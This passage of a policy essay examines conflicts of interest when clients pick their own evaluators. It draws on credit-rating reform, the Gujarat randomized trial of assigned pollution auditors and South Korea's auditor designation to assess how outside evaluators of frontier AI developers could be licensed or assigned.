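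Contracts can also give evaluators some protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends setting out access rights in advance, so that a developer is less able to cut off an evaluator that has found something worrying. It also warns that an assessment loses credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. However, such terms protect only the current review.

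Governments have begun to write their own guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public AI institutes whose members include the US, the UK and the European Union, published a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July. Shared guidance could eventually give inspectors a standard to inspect against. At present, evaluators often work out the standard with the client. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence evaluates AI systems for businesses, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she helps clients "define good" in every job. A client that helps set the standard may get a favorable result even from a strict evaluator.

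### Licensing private verifiers

Several proposals would have government oversee private evaluators but let developers choose among them. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the first in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Government licenses several private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, and each developer buys its regulation from one of them. Government sets the goals of regulation, and the private regulators work out how to meet them. Clark and Hadfield hoped this would attract money and talent to inventing better methods of regulation.

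Developers might hire the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, replies that private regulators would compete on price and convenience rather than quality, because each would have to show that it achieved the required outcomes to get and keep a licence. In banking, for example, government might set a measurable level of consumer access to credit and let private regulators decide how banks should reach it.

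The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer that earned a certificate from a licensed private body would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the body lost its licence, its certificates would presumably lose their value, so developers would have some reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

Fathom promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Some American states have adopted versions of the idea. In its statement on a federal bill, Fathom (2026) argued for competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice.

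All three rely on loss of licence to make L large. How large depends on how many clients a verifier has. Suppose it has N clients, each worth the same amount V in future business, and faces no other penalty for leniency. Losing its licence then costs it NV, and the honesty condition becomes

r > qN

The result doesn't depend on how much each client is worth. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing a client by 30 percentage points, a verifier with 100 clients has reason to be honest once the chance of exposure passes 0.3%, but one with three clients has reason to be honest only above 10%. Frontier AI has very few developers, so the threat of losing a licence is much weaker there than in an industry with hundreds of firms. Licensing more verifiers makes the problem worse, because each has fewer clients and a dissatisfied developer has more verifiers to switch to.

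Verifiers would have more to lose if they also worked for the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, also want IVOs to do this, but their reason is that a model's risks depend on how people use it. Several of these authors run evaluation organizations, so they could benefit from a wider market. They also argue that "momentum is outpacing design", since legislators are adopting IVOs before anyone has settled how to oversee them.

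### Can a government recognize a lax verifier?

Governments would license private verifiers partly because they lack enough experts to evaluate frontier models themselves. But the threat of losing a licence only works if the government can tell when a verifier has been lax. That seems to require the same experts, and a government that had them might as well do the evaluations itself.

*Both eyes open* (2023) presents a formal model of a regulatory market in which paying private regulators only for the unsafe behaviour they catch works badly. Developers adjust to how closely regulators are looking, so regulators gain little from better methods. In the model, it works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught, which requires the government to find out what they missed.

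Proponents reply that judging results takes less expertise than producing them. A transport ministry can count crashes without understanding a self-driving car's software, and it can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved cars crash too often. This is a good answer for harms that are common and easy to count.

Judging verifiers by their results doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose that strict verification keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, and lax verification lets it rise to 1%. Over ten years, the strict verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has about 90%. A government that waits for results usually can't tell them apart, and when it can, the disaster will already have happened.

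Smaller failures would give a government more evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after a system is deployed, using incident reports. After an event like the attack on Hugging Face, a government could check whether the developer's verifier had noticed the weakness beforehand. This would raise q for dangers that first appear in minor accidents, but not for those that give no warning.

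Inspection probably works better than waiting for outcomes. In 2025 the PCAOB examined about 64 audits at each of the Big Four, a small part of their work, and it needed fewer auditors than the firms it checked. A government could similarly repeat a random sample of AI evaluations. Leniency would stop being profitable for the verifier with three clients if the government rechecked just over 10% of its work and always recognized a lenient report. If the government recognized only half of the lenient reports, it would have to recheck more than 20%.

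The government would therefore need fewer experts than the verifiers employ, but equally good ones. It could start with the staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK AI Security Institute. It would also have to be willing to revoke a licence, which is difficult when there are few competent verifiers and developers can't lawfully release models without one. A government that had built this capacity might know enough about verifiers to assign them to developers itself, which would lower r directly.

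## The plan to assign credit raters through a public board

The United States came close to having credit raters assigned independently in 2010, when the Senate voted to stop issuers of complex securities from choosing who gave those securities their first rating. Congress then ordered a study of the plan instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees rating agencies, has not put the plan into practice.

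The plan is known as the Franken–Wicker amendment, after Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. Franken told the Senate that the idea came from some academics and David Raboy, chief economist at the law firm Patton Boggs, according to the Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010).

### How assignment would have worked

The amendment covered structured finance products, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts, such as CDOs and mortgage securities. It left out ordinary corporate and government bonds. The full text is in an appendix to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, which the agency issued in May 2011. It sets out the following steps:

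1. A rating agency applies to a new Credit Rating Agency Board to rate one or more categories of security, and the board judges whether it has the staff and technical skill.
2. An issuer that wants a first rating sends its request to the board. It can't approach an agency itself.
3. The board picks a qualified agency by a method it has published. The method could be a lottery or a rotation, but it can't take account of which agency the issuer would prefer.
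4. The agency can refuse, but has to explain why in writing, and the SEC publishes the explanation. The board then picks another agency.
5. The agency rates the security and charges the issuer a reasonable fee. The rating carries a disclaimer that the government has not evaluated or approved it.
6. At least once a year, the board evaluates each agency on how its rated securities performed, how accurate it was compared with other agencies and how well its methods worked. The board can then give accurate agencies more assignments and inaccurate ones fewer.

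Issuers would have kept paying for ratings. Agencies would normally have set their own fees, though the board could have made rules about them. The board would have charged the agencies to cover its own costs.

Investors would have held a majority of the board's seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. Franken stressed that no seat was reserved for a government official. But the SEC would have appointed the first members for four years, written the procedures for electing their successors and regulated the board's work, so the government would have had more influence than the list of seats suggests.

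An investor majority would not have guaranteed strict ratings either. The research on Egan-Jones suggests that insurers can gain from generous ratings. The amendment stopped board members from taking gifts or loans from agencies, issuers or investors, but it did not bar members whose employers owned the bonds being rated.

After the assigned rating, an issuer could buy as many others as it liked from agencies of its choice. Franken saw the first rating as a check on the rest, because an inflated second rating would look odd beside an honest first one. But an agency might inflate an assigned rating to win some of that other work from the issuer.

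The honesty condition gives a rough idea of how serious this weakness is. In the earlier example, a client was worth $5 million in future work, and leniency stopped paying once that value fell below about $3.3 million. An issuer can't punish an agency by withholding work that the board assigns, so if the board controlled more than a third of the $5 million, the agency would have reason to be honest even though the issuer still assigned the rest. A partial system can work, but the share of work it must cover depends on numbers nobody knows for real agencies.

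### From a Senate vote to a study

The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35 on May 13, 2010 (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). Fortune's *No Franken scare for Moody's* (2010) quoted a Bank of America analyst who expected the effect on Moody's and S&P to be "surprisingly modest", largely because the market for structured securities had already collapsed. Moody's revenue from rating them had fallen by two-thirds since 2006. The smaller market made the plan less of a threat to the agencies, but the board would also have started with much less work to assign.

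The final Dodd-Frank Act became law that July without creating the board. Section 939F gave the SEC two years to study how to assign raters and report to Congress. The SEC then had to set up a system that kept issuers from choosing their first rater, using the Senate's version unless it decided that another would serve investors and the public better.

The SEC had a lot of room despite this firm-sounding instruction. It had to act only as it found "necessary or appropriate", and the section set no deadline for a rule. If the SEC wasn't convinced, it could keep studying the plan without openly rejecting it.

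SEC staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, about five months late. The commissioners took no position on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff weighed the costs and benefits of three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing data with other rating agencies, and new ways of paying rating agencies.

When the SEC asked for comments in 2011, it had described four new ways of paying:

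- Large investors own a rating agency, and every issuer has to get one rating from it and another from an agency of its choice.
- Agencies earn a fee from issuers and investors when a security is first sold, and further fees each time it changes hands.
- Issuers pay an administrator, any agency can rate the security, and the investors who hold it decide which agencies get the money.
- Everyone who uses a rating pays for it, including anyone with a rated security in their audited accounts, and auditors check that they have paid.

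The third of these, the designation model, comes closest to paying agencies for good research, because investors see the ratings before they divide up the fees. But investors who already hold a bond usually don't want it downgraded, so they might reward the agencies that are slowest to downgrade it.

Supporters of assignment argued that it would remove the conflict of interest from at least one rating and give smaller agencies a chance. The SEC estimated that the three largest agencies had produced about 94% of the ratings of structured products outstanding in 2011. Under the amendment, a small agency could win work by being accurate, without having to persuade a bank to hire it. Franken said several of the smaller agencies supported him.

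The staff had three main doubts. Issuers could still shop around for the ratings they bought after the first one. Some agencies might not apply to take part. Even if most applied, the market might change little. The evidence on CDOs supports the first doubt. The other two were predictions that only a trial could have tested.

The staff did not choose among the three courses. They recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the findings. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described this as a call for more research before any decision.

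The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013, and Franken was still pressing the issue on the Senate floor two months later. In 2014 the SEC adopted a large set of new rules for rating agencies, but none of them created an assignment system. The SEC seems not to have adopted one since.

### Opening the data to agencies that nobody hired

The SEC had adopted Rule 17g-5's data-sharing requirements in late 2009, before the Senate vote. It wanted agencies that an issuer hadn't hired to be able to publish rival ratings.

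When an issuer or its bank hires an agency, the agency lists the deal on a password-protected website, with the date the rating process began. The listing links to a second website, where the bank has to post all information at the same time as it gives it to the hired agency. Any other registered agency can use both sites for free if it certifies that it wants the data only for ratings. The SEC hoped banks would find it harder to pressure the agency they had hired if a rival could expose an inflated rating.

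This raises q, the chance of exposure in the honesty condition, and still lets the issuer choose its agency. Egan-Jones's effect on S&P's corporate ratings suggests that it could work, as long as rivals actually publish.

Few agencies seem to have rated securities without being hired to do so. Rating a complex security takes skilled staff, and the issuer pays an unhired agency nothing. Investors are discouraged from paying for a second opinion because others can benefit from it for free. An agency also has little reason to embarrass a bank that it hopes will hire it next month. Egan-Jones was different because investors already paid it.

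Practical obstacles may have made this worse. In 2011 the SEC asked whether unhired agencies had enough time between the posting of the data and the sale of the security, and whether banks made them accept terms that the hired agency did not face. It raised the possibility of a compulsory waiting period before the hired agency could publish, which would give unhired agencies more time but would not pay them for the work.

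A similar rule for AI could give every qualified evaluator the same access that a developer gives its preferred evaluator. Experience with Rule 17g-5 suggests that such a rule would need funding, and probably also some evaluators who did not hope to work for that developer.

### Would agencies have stopped trying?

An agency that gets work from a lottery may have no reason to improve, because it doesn't have to win customers. The SEC asked whether each qualified agency would be entitled to a share of the deals. If so, an agency could make more money by accepting more assignments than it could handle and spending less time on each. Agencies might also charge too much if the board let them set their own fees, since the issuer couldn't go elsewhere. If the board set fees too low, agencies might cut corners or leave.

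This objection is reasonable, but the existing competition was a poor alternative, as Fitch's growth suggests. Assignment would have ended the competition to please issuers, but the evidence does not show that agencies would then have worked hard. The amendment relied on the annual evaluations to motivate them, so the plan depended heavily on the board's ability to recognize a good rating.

### Judging accuracy when defaults are rare

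Even defaults, the most obvious test of a rating, provide little evidence about the accuracy of top ratings, because securities with those ratings should almost never default. Suppose that two agencies each give a AAA rating to 100 securities. The careful agency's securities each have a 0.5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the lenient agency's each have a 2% chance. If defaults are independent, then even after the board waits five years, the lenient agency will have more defaults only about 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the two will tie or the careful agency will look worse.

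Real defaults are correlated, which makes the problem worse. Mortgage securities can all do well while house prices rise and then fail together. During the good years the board might have had almost no evidence to tell agencies apart, and inflated ratings issued in those years do the most damage later.

The board could also have looked at downgrades, since they are much more common than defaults. But agencies decide when to downgrade, so counting downgrades would reward an agency for leaving an inflated rating unchanged. The SEC also pointed out that the length of the test period could distort ratings. With a long period, an agency might rate everything low to avoid a later downgrade, and with a short one it might rate everything high. Comparing each agency with its rivals, as the amendment required, would have caught some outliers, but it might also have encouraged agencies to copy one another.

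This objection has the firmest basis of them all, because it follows from how rare defaults are at the top of the rating scale. It is much weaker lower down, where defaults are common enough to count. It also applies mainly to the system of rewards, since a plain lottery would have taken the choice of rater away from the issuer without any measure of accuracy.

### Endorsement, liability and the Constitution

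Critics worried that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government seal of approval and do less checking of their own. The disclaimer was meant to prevent this, but no investor ever saw one, so it is unknown whether it would have worked. Ratings already had some official status because federal laws referred to them. Senator George LeMieux proposed deleting those references, and the Dodd-Frank Act included measures to reduce reliance on ratings. An assignment board could have worked against those measures by making ratings look more trustworthy, though some extra trust would have been justified if the ratings had become more accurate.

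Liability was less clear. The amendment left the agencies' existing legal duties in place, so an assigned agency would still have answered for its own work. It gave the board no immunity but did not settle whether an investor who lost money could hold the board liable for picking a bad agency. The SEC raised a related worry about holding back part of an agency's fee and giving it to investors if the security defaulted, which was that investors might come to expect compensation for their losses, even though the fee is tiny compared with the sum invested.

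The SEC also asked lawyers whether assignment would violate the Constitution, without saying how it might. An issuer could perhaps have argued that the government had no right to make it pay for the opinion of an agency it hadn't chosen. However, agencies could refuse assignments and publish independent ratings whenever they wished, and issuers could buy more opinions. No court has ruled on the question because the board was never created.

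The SEC could have answered several of these questions at modest risk by running a trial on one category of security, but it held a roundtable instead. The amendment already had rating agencies qualify separately for each category, and a lottery would have made it easy to compare assigned ratings with purchased ones.

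## A randomized trial of assigned auditors in Gujarat

In 2009 and 2010 the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a regulator in India, held a trial of assigned auditors, letting four economists change how a few hundred factories got their environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and that the factories then polluted less. The trial is unusually direct evidence on independent assignment, although the economists changed several other things at the same time.

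### Auditors hired by the factories

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The state pollution board had too few staff to properly inspect the roughly 20,000 factories it regulated. Each audited factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the board.

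The court had included several of the safeguards that financial audit relies on. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. If the board caught an auditor filing a false report, it could take away the auditor's certificate and void its reports on other factories.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow up on them, but lost.

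Judging by their prices, many auditors probably weren't doing the work. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about $800. Factories that still hired their own auditors reported paying about $480 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200.

To find out what the factories really emitted, the researchers paid engineering colleges to carry out back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods as the auditors. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke, of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

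The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They should have if factories were cleaning up just enough to stay legal, or if officials had set the limit to suit the factories. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors did. Auditors probably wrote down some of the false readings to save the cost of measuring, since the true numbers for those factories would have pleased the clients more.

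Temporary clean-ups, rather than false reports, may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks, but not much of it. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, while the back-checks were unannounced. But auditors in the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance, and most of the gap disappeared there.

### What the researchers changed

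The trial covered all 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers judged to need this kind of audit. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the factories paid nothing into the pool.
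3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would choose.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

The researchers set no penalty for inaccurate reports in the first year, though auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme. For the second year they scored each auditor on each pollutant as follows:

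score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

Each auditor's score was the mean of two averages, one for water pollutants and one for air pollutants. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks would score zero. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900. Since overstatements could cancel understatements, the formula rewarded auditors more for being unbiased than for being precise.

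The main results cover five water pollutants and three air pollutants (sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates). Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges back-check factories under both systems. At factories still under the old system, auditors didn't know their work might be back-checked, and the results didn't affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at factories in both groups.

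### What happened to the reports and the pollution

| Measure | Under the old system | Change under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with back-checks | 28.8 percentage points | Down 23.4 points |
| Extra readings that auditors put just below the limit, compared with back-checks | 27.0 percentage points | Down 18.5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | Down 0.21 |
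| Factories' emissions after the trial | | Down 0.21 standard deviations |

The 80% figure comes from the first row. Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings within the limit, while back-checks found about 56%. The new system removed roughly 80% of that difference.

Pollution varied so much between factories that 0.21 standard deviations is a large amount. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste will take out of a river, it is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

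The new auditors were not perfectly honest either. They still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

The fall in emissions is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre behind the trial, gives the fall as 28%, but that figure does not appear in the original article.

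The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, many of which remained over the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit.

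Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call the estimate tentative, and it leaves out part of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

### The same firms under two systems

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The researchers could therefore compare each firm's reports on factories that had hired it with its reports on factories it had been assigned. This comparison matters because the new system paid well, so it might have attracted better auditors without making anyone more honest.

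Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the factory hadn't chosen them. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so better recruits can't explain the result. Nor can the extra income or knowing they were in a study, since both would have affected a firm's work under either system. This suggests that the false reports came from the terms on which auditors worked, and that replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would not have fixed the main problem.

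The result is weaker in the most demanding analysis, in which the researchers compared each firm with itself and also subtracted the back-check readings. The improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. This analysis used far fewer readings.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Assignment, central payment and back-checks began together, and the trial had too few factories to test each separately. In the honesty condition, the trial lowered the risk of losing a client and raised the chance of exposure at the same time. Auditors reported higher pollution under the new system from the first season, before accuracy affected their pay, so some combination of assignment, central payment and back-checks must have had an effect.

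The evidence on accuracy pay comes from its introduction at the start of the second year. During the first year, reported pollution under the new system gradually fell, presumably because factories were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump under the old system. Duflo and colleagues conclude that accuracy pay had an effect of its own.

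That is plausible, but it requires that nothing else changed at the start of the year. To explain the bonus, the researchers had applied the formula to each auditor's first-year readings. Learning how far its numbers were from the back-checks might have made an auditor more careful even without the bonus. More firms had also joined the new system by then.

Back-checks may also work even when clients choose their own auditors. In the last season of the trial, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at factories still under the old system, perhaps because they realized that someone could check their work there too. The researchers treat this finding as tentative because they had not designed the trial to test it.

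The trial provides almost no evidence about the effect of central payment by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that if auditors had been paid from a central pool but not assigned, factories could have kept choosing lenient ones. They also doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

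In theory the parts also depend on one another. A factory can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose, but back-checks raise the bribe the auditor will demand. An auditor that faces back-checks but relies on factories to hire it can still profit from a reputation for leniency. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling may still invent the numbers. This reasoning is convincing, but the trial tested only the whole package, so it gives limited support for introducing assignment alone.

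### Gujarat adopted only part of the package

Gujarat's board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission to change a system the court had created. The reform took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so factories no longer choose them, and neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits a particular factory. According to J-PAL, factories are again paying for the audits, at a fixed price.

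The board had still not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions "which were practicable". 3ie did not get a specific reason, but suspected a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from existing auditors.

Random assignment seems to have lasted. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from a compliance company, mentions it in the arrangements for 2020, and a report by India's national auditor, the CAG, describes the board assigning auditors every year. But according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*, the CAG complained that the audit reports were not public and left out the total amount of pollution and the data from chimneys. Outsiders would struggle to tell from such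 reports whether the auditors had stayed honest. The trial can't show whether assignment alone keeps auditors honest, because it always combined assignment with back-checks.

Pollution boards in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but did not adopt them. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform, and both kept their existing rules, under which factories certify their own compliance.

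In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and leave fees to later guidelines. But the list of auditors' duties also includes audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company behind the project. If this covers compulsory audits, companies could again choose their own auditors.

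The national scheme is still being set up. In March 2026 the government put the National Productivity Council, a public body, in charge of certifying and registering auditors for five years. The council said on its website that application forms would be "available soon". It also withdrew draft certification guidelines that went online by mistake, in a notice titled *Corrigendum*.

A public body that assigns auditors can have its own conflict of interest. Permits are the largest source of income for several state pollution boards, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). A board that depends on permit fees may not want auditors who give it reasons to refuse permits. Software that picks auditors at random limits the board's influence over who is picked, but the board still decides how to respond to their reports.

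### How much of this applies to AI?

Gujarat's old system was unusually bad. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called it a straw man and doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to show that randomly assigned auditors would do better. He added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. But Duflo and colleagues had written that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

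The objection is a little unfair, since most countries still let companies hire their own auditors and few people had measured the consequences. But it matters for AI, because many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up their readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. If the evaluators are already mostly honest, there is less dishonesty for assignment to remove, and the improvement would probably be much smaller than 80%.

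A pollution reading is also much easier to back-check than most findings about AI, because it is a number with a legal limit and a second team can measure it again within days. Some AI capability tests are nearly as easy to check. But two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, even if neither was lenient. Paying evaluators to agree with a back-check could do harm in such cases, because they would earn more by guessing what the second evaluator will think.

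Detecting understatement also takes many findings. If two honest readings of the same factory typically differ by one standard deviation, it would take about 45 back-checks to clearly distinguish an average understatement of 0.3 standard deviations, the level under Gujarat's old system, from chance. An audit team with 15 factories could take about 360 readings a year across eight pollutants, and back-checking 20% of them would give 72 comparisons. Readings from the same factory are related, so they provide less information than 72 independent comparisons would, but the board could still learn something useful about a team within a year or two. An AI evaluator that reviewed six safety arguments a year would need more than seven years to produce 45 comparisons, even if someone repeated every review.

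More auditors volunteered for the new system in Gujarat than the researchers needed, but the supply of auditors would be a problem in AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they first have to learn how a client works, which adds to the case for long terms in AI.

Assigning auditors also did not stop factories from avoiding the audit altogether. In both years, about 30% of those in the new system submitted no report, although the penalty could be closure. Some had changed products or shut down, or disputed that the rule applied to them. The researchers suspect that some especially dirty factories skipped the audit under the old system. An AI developer can avoid evaluation in the same way if it is free to refuse one or to release a model without one. The emissions results also suggest that a developer may change very little, even after an accurate report,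 if nobody penalizes it for bad results.

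## Audit systems in which the client does not choose the auditor

For two years, a few hundred factories in Gujarat had assigned auditors who were paid with outside money. South Korea and England have assigned auditors to far more clients for much longer, and the clients pay for the audits. Their results look less impressive. Researchers disagree about whether Korean audits improved, and in England almost all audits of local councils were late for several years. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can choose who reviews a financial company but usually lets the company propose someone.

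| | South Korean companies | English local government | FCA reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The regulator, for three years in every nine | A central body, Public Sector Audit Appointments | The company, with the FCA's approval, or the FCA itself |
| Who pays | The company | The local body | The company |
| Who sets the fee | The company and the auditor agree on it | The central body | Whoever hires the reviewer agrees on it |
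| Length of appointment | Three years | Five years | One review |

### South Korea's nine-year cycle

South Korea has assigned auditors to some companies since 1991. Ryu, in *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion*, describes the original rule as an exception for companies that were highly likely to manipulate their accounts. A government commission chose the auditors for these companies, while all other companies hired their own.

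The government extended the rule after a scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. The company's auditor, Anjin, overlooked an accounting fraud of 5.7 trillion won (about $5 billion), according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. A new law on external audits took effect in November 2018 and introduced periodic designation. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept the regulator's choice for the next three, after which it can choose again. The rule also covers some large unlisted companies.

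The older rule, now called discretionary designation, still exists and affects more companies than periodic designation. 박승욱 reports in *지난해 감사인 지정회사 1971곳…3년 연속 증가* that the regulator designated auditors for 1,971 companies in 2025, 525 of them under the periodic rule and 1,446 under the discretionary one. The discretionary group included 475 companies that were preparing to list on the stock exchange, 381 that had failed to appoint an auditor and 196 that met criteria for financial weakness. Of the country's 2,752 listed companies, 961, or about 35%, had an auditor they hadn't chosen.

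Periodic designation could also make auditors more careful during the six years of free choice, because they know that another firm will eventually take over the client and will have no reason to defend their decisions. In the honesty condition, this raises q, the chance of exposure. Periodic designation is weaker than a back-check, because the new auditor examines later accounts and doesn't repeat the old audit, but the new auditor can still find some old errors that carry over from one year's accounts to the next.

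### Korean audit fees more than doubled

The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won (about $110,000) in 2017 to 283 million won (about $250,000) in 2021, according to industry figures in Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Asia Business Daily also reports that listed companies' total audit fees grew by 128% from 2018 to 2022, while their assets grew by 27.6% and consumer prices by 8.7%.

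Periodic designation probably didn't cause the whole increase. The same reform introduced standard audit hours and stricter rules for companies' internal accounting systems, and both meant more work for auditors. Fees before the reform may also have been too low, since companies could threaten to hire a cheaper firm.

But some of the increase seems to come from companies' weaker bargaining power. In 2018 and 2019, the Big Four charged more per hour than smaller audit firms. In 2020, when designated auditors began work under the new rule, smaller firms charged 100,000 won an hour and the Big Four 94,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Major Shift in Accounting Market Since New External Audit Act*. A company can't leave its designated auditor over price, and smaller firms may have gained most from this because they previously had to undercut the Big Four.

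Companies complain that they now spend more time and money on audits with no guarantee that the audits are any better, as Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act* reports.

### Did Korean audits get better?

In most studies, researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of manipulation in the company's accounts. They often use accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for. They estimate how large a company's accruals would normally be and treat the unexplained remainder, called discretionary accruals, as a possible sign that managers adjusted the profit and the auditor let them.

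The older, discretionary rule seems to have achieved little by this measure. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) compared the same companies in years with and without a designated auditor. It found no improvement in accruals, audit hours, the share of critical audit opinions or the tendency to just reach profit targets. Some research on the old rule disagrees. The comparison is also difficult because the regulator often designated auditors for companies in trouble, which have more to hide. An auditor designated for a short period could also hope that the company would hire it afterwards, so it still had some reason to please the client.

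Periodic designation allows a better test because the calendar triggers it, whether or not a company is in trouble. Even so, the studies contradict each other:

- *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the system's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average at companies with designated auditors.
- *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* compared the change at designated companies with the change at companies that still chose their own auditors. It found that designation significantly improved audit quality.
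- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, looked at whether companies moved profit between years to make their earnings look steady. They found better reporting under designation.

The study that found an average fall in audit quality also found that quality rose at companies whose previous auditor had stayed for at least six years. It therefore recommends limiting designation to those companies. The current rule applies to any company that has freely chosen its auditors for six years, even if it changed them several times.

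This finding suggests that some of the benefit comes from replacing an auditor that had grown too close to its client, whoever chooses the replacement. Periodic designation always brings in a new firm, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of assignment from that of rotation. Rotation may also hide some of the benefit of assignment, because the auditor leaves just as it has learned how the company works. In Italy, audited earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a company changed audit firms, and a Korean designation lasts exactly three years.

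Lower accruals may not mean better audits. In Asia Business Daily's *[Dimmed Accounting Reform] ①*, companies argue that designated auditors may just have rejected every accounting treatment except the most common one. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but their argument is reasonable. An auditor that can't lose its client has less reason to be lenient, but also less reason to drop a mistaken objection.

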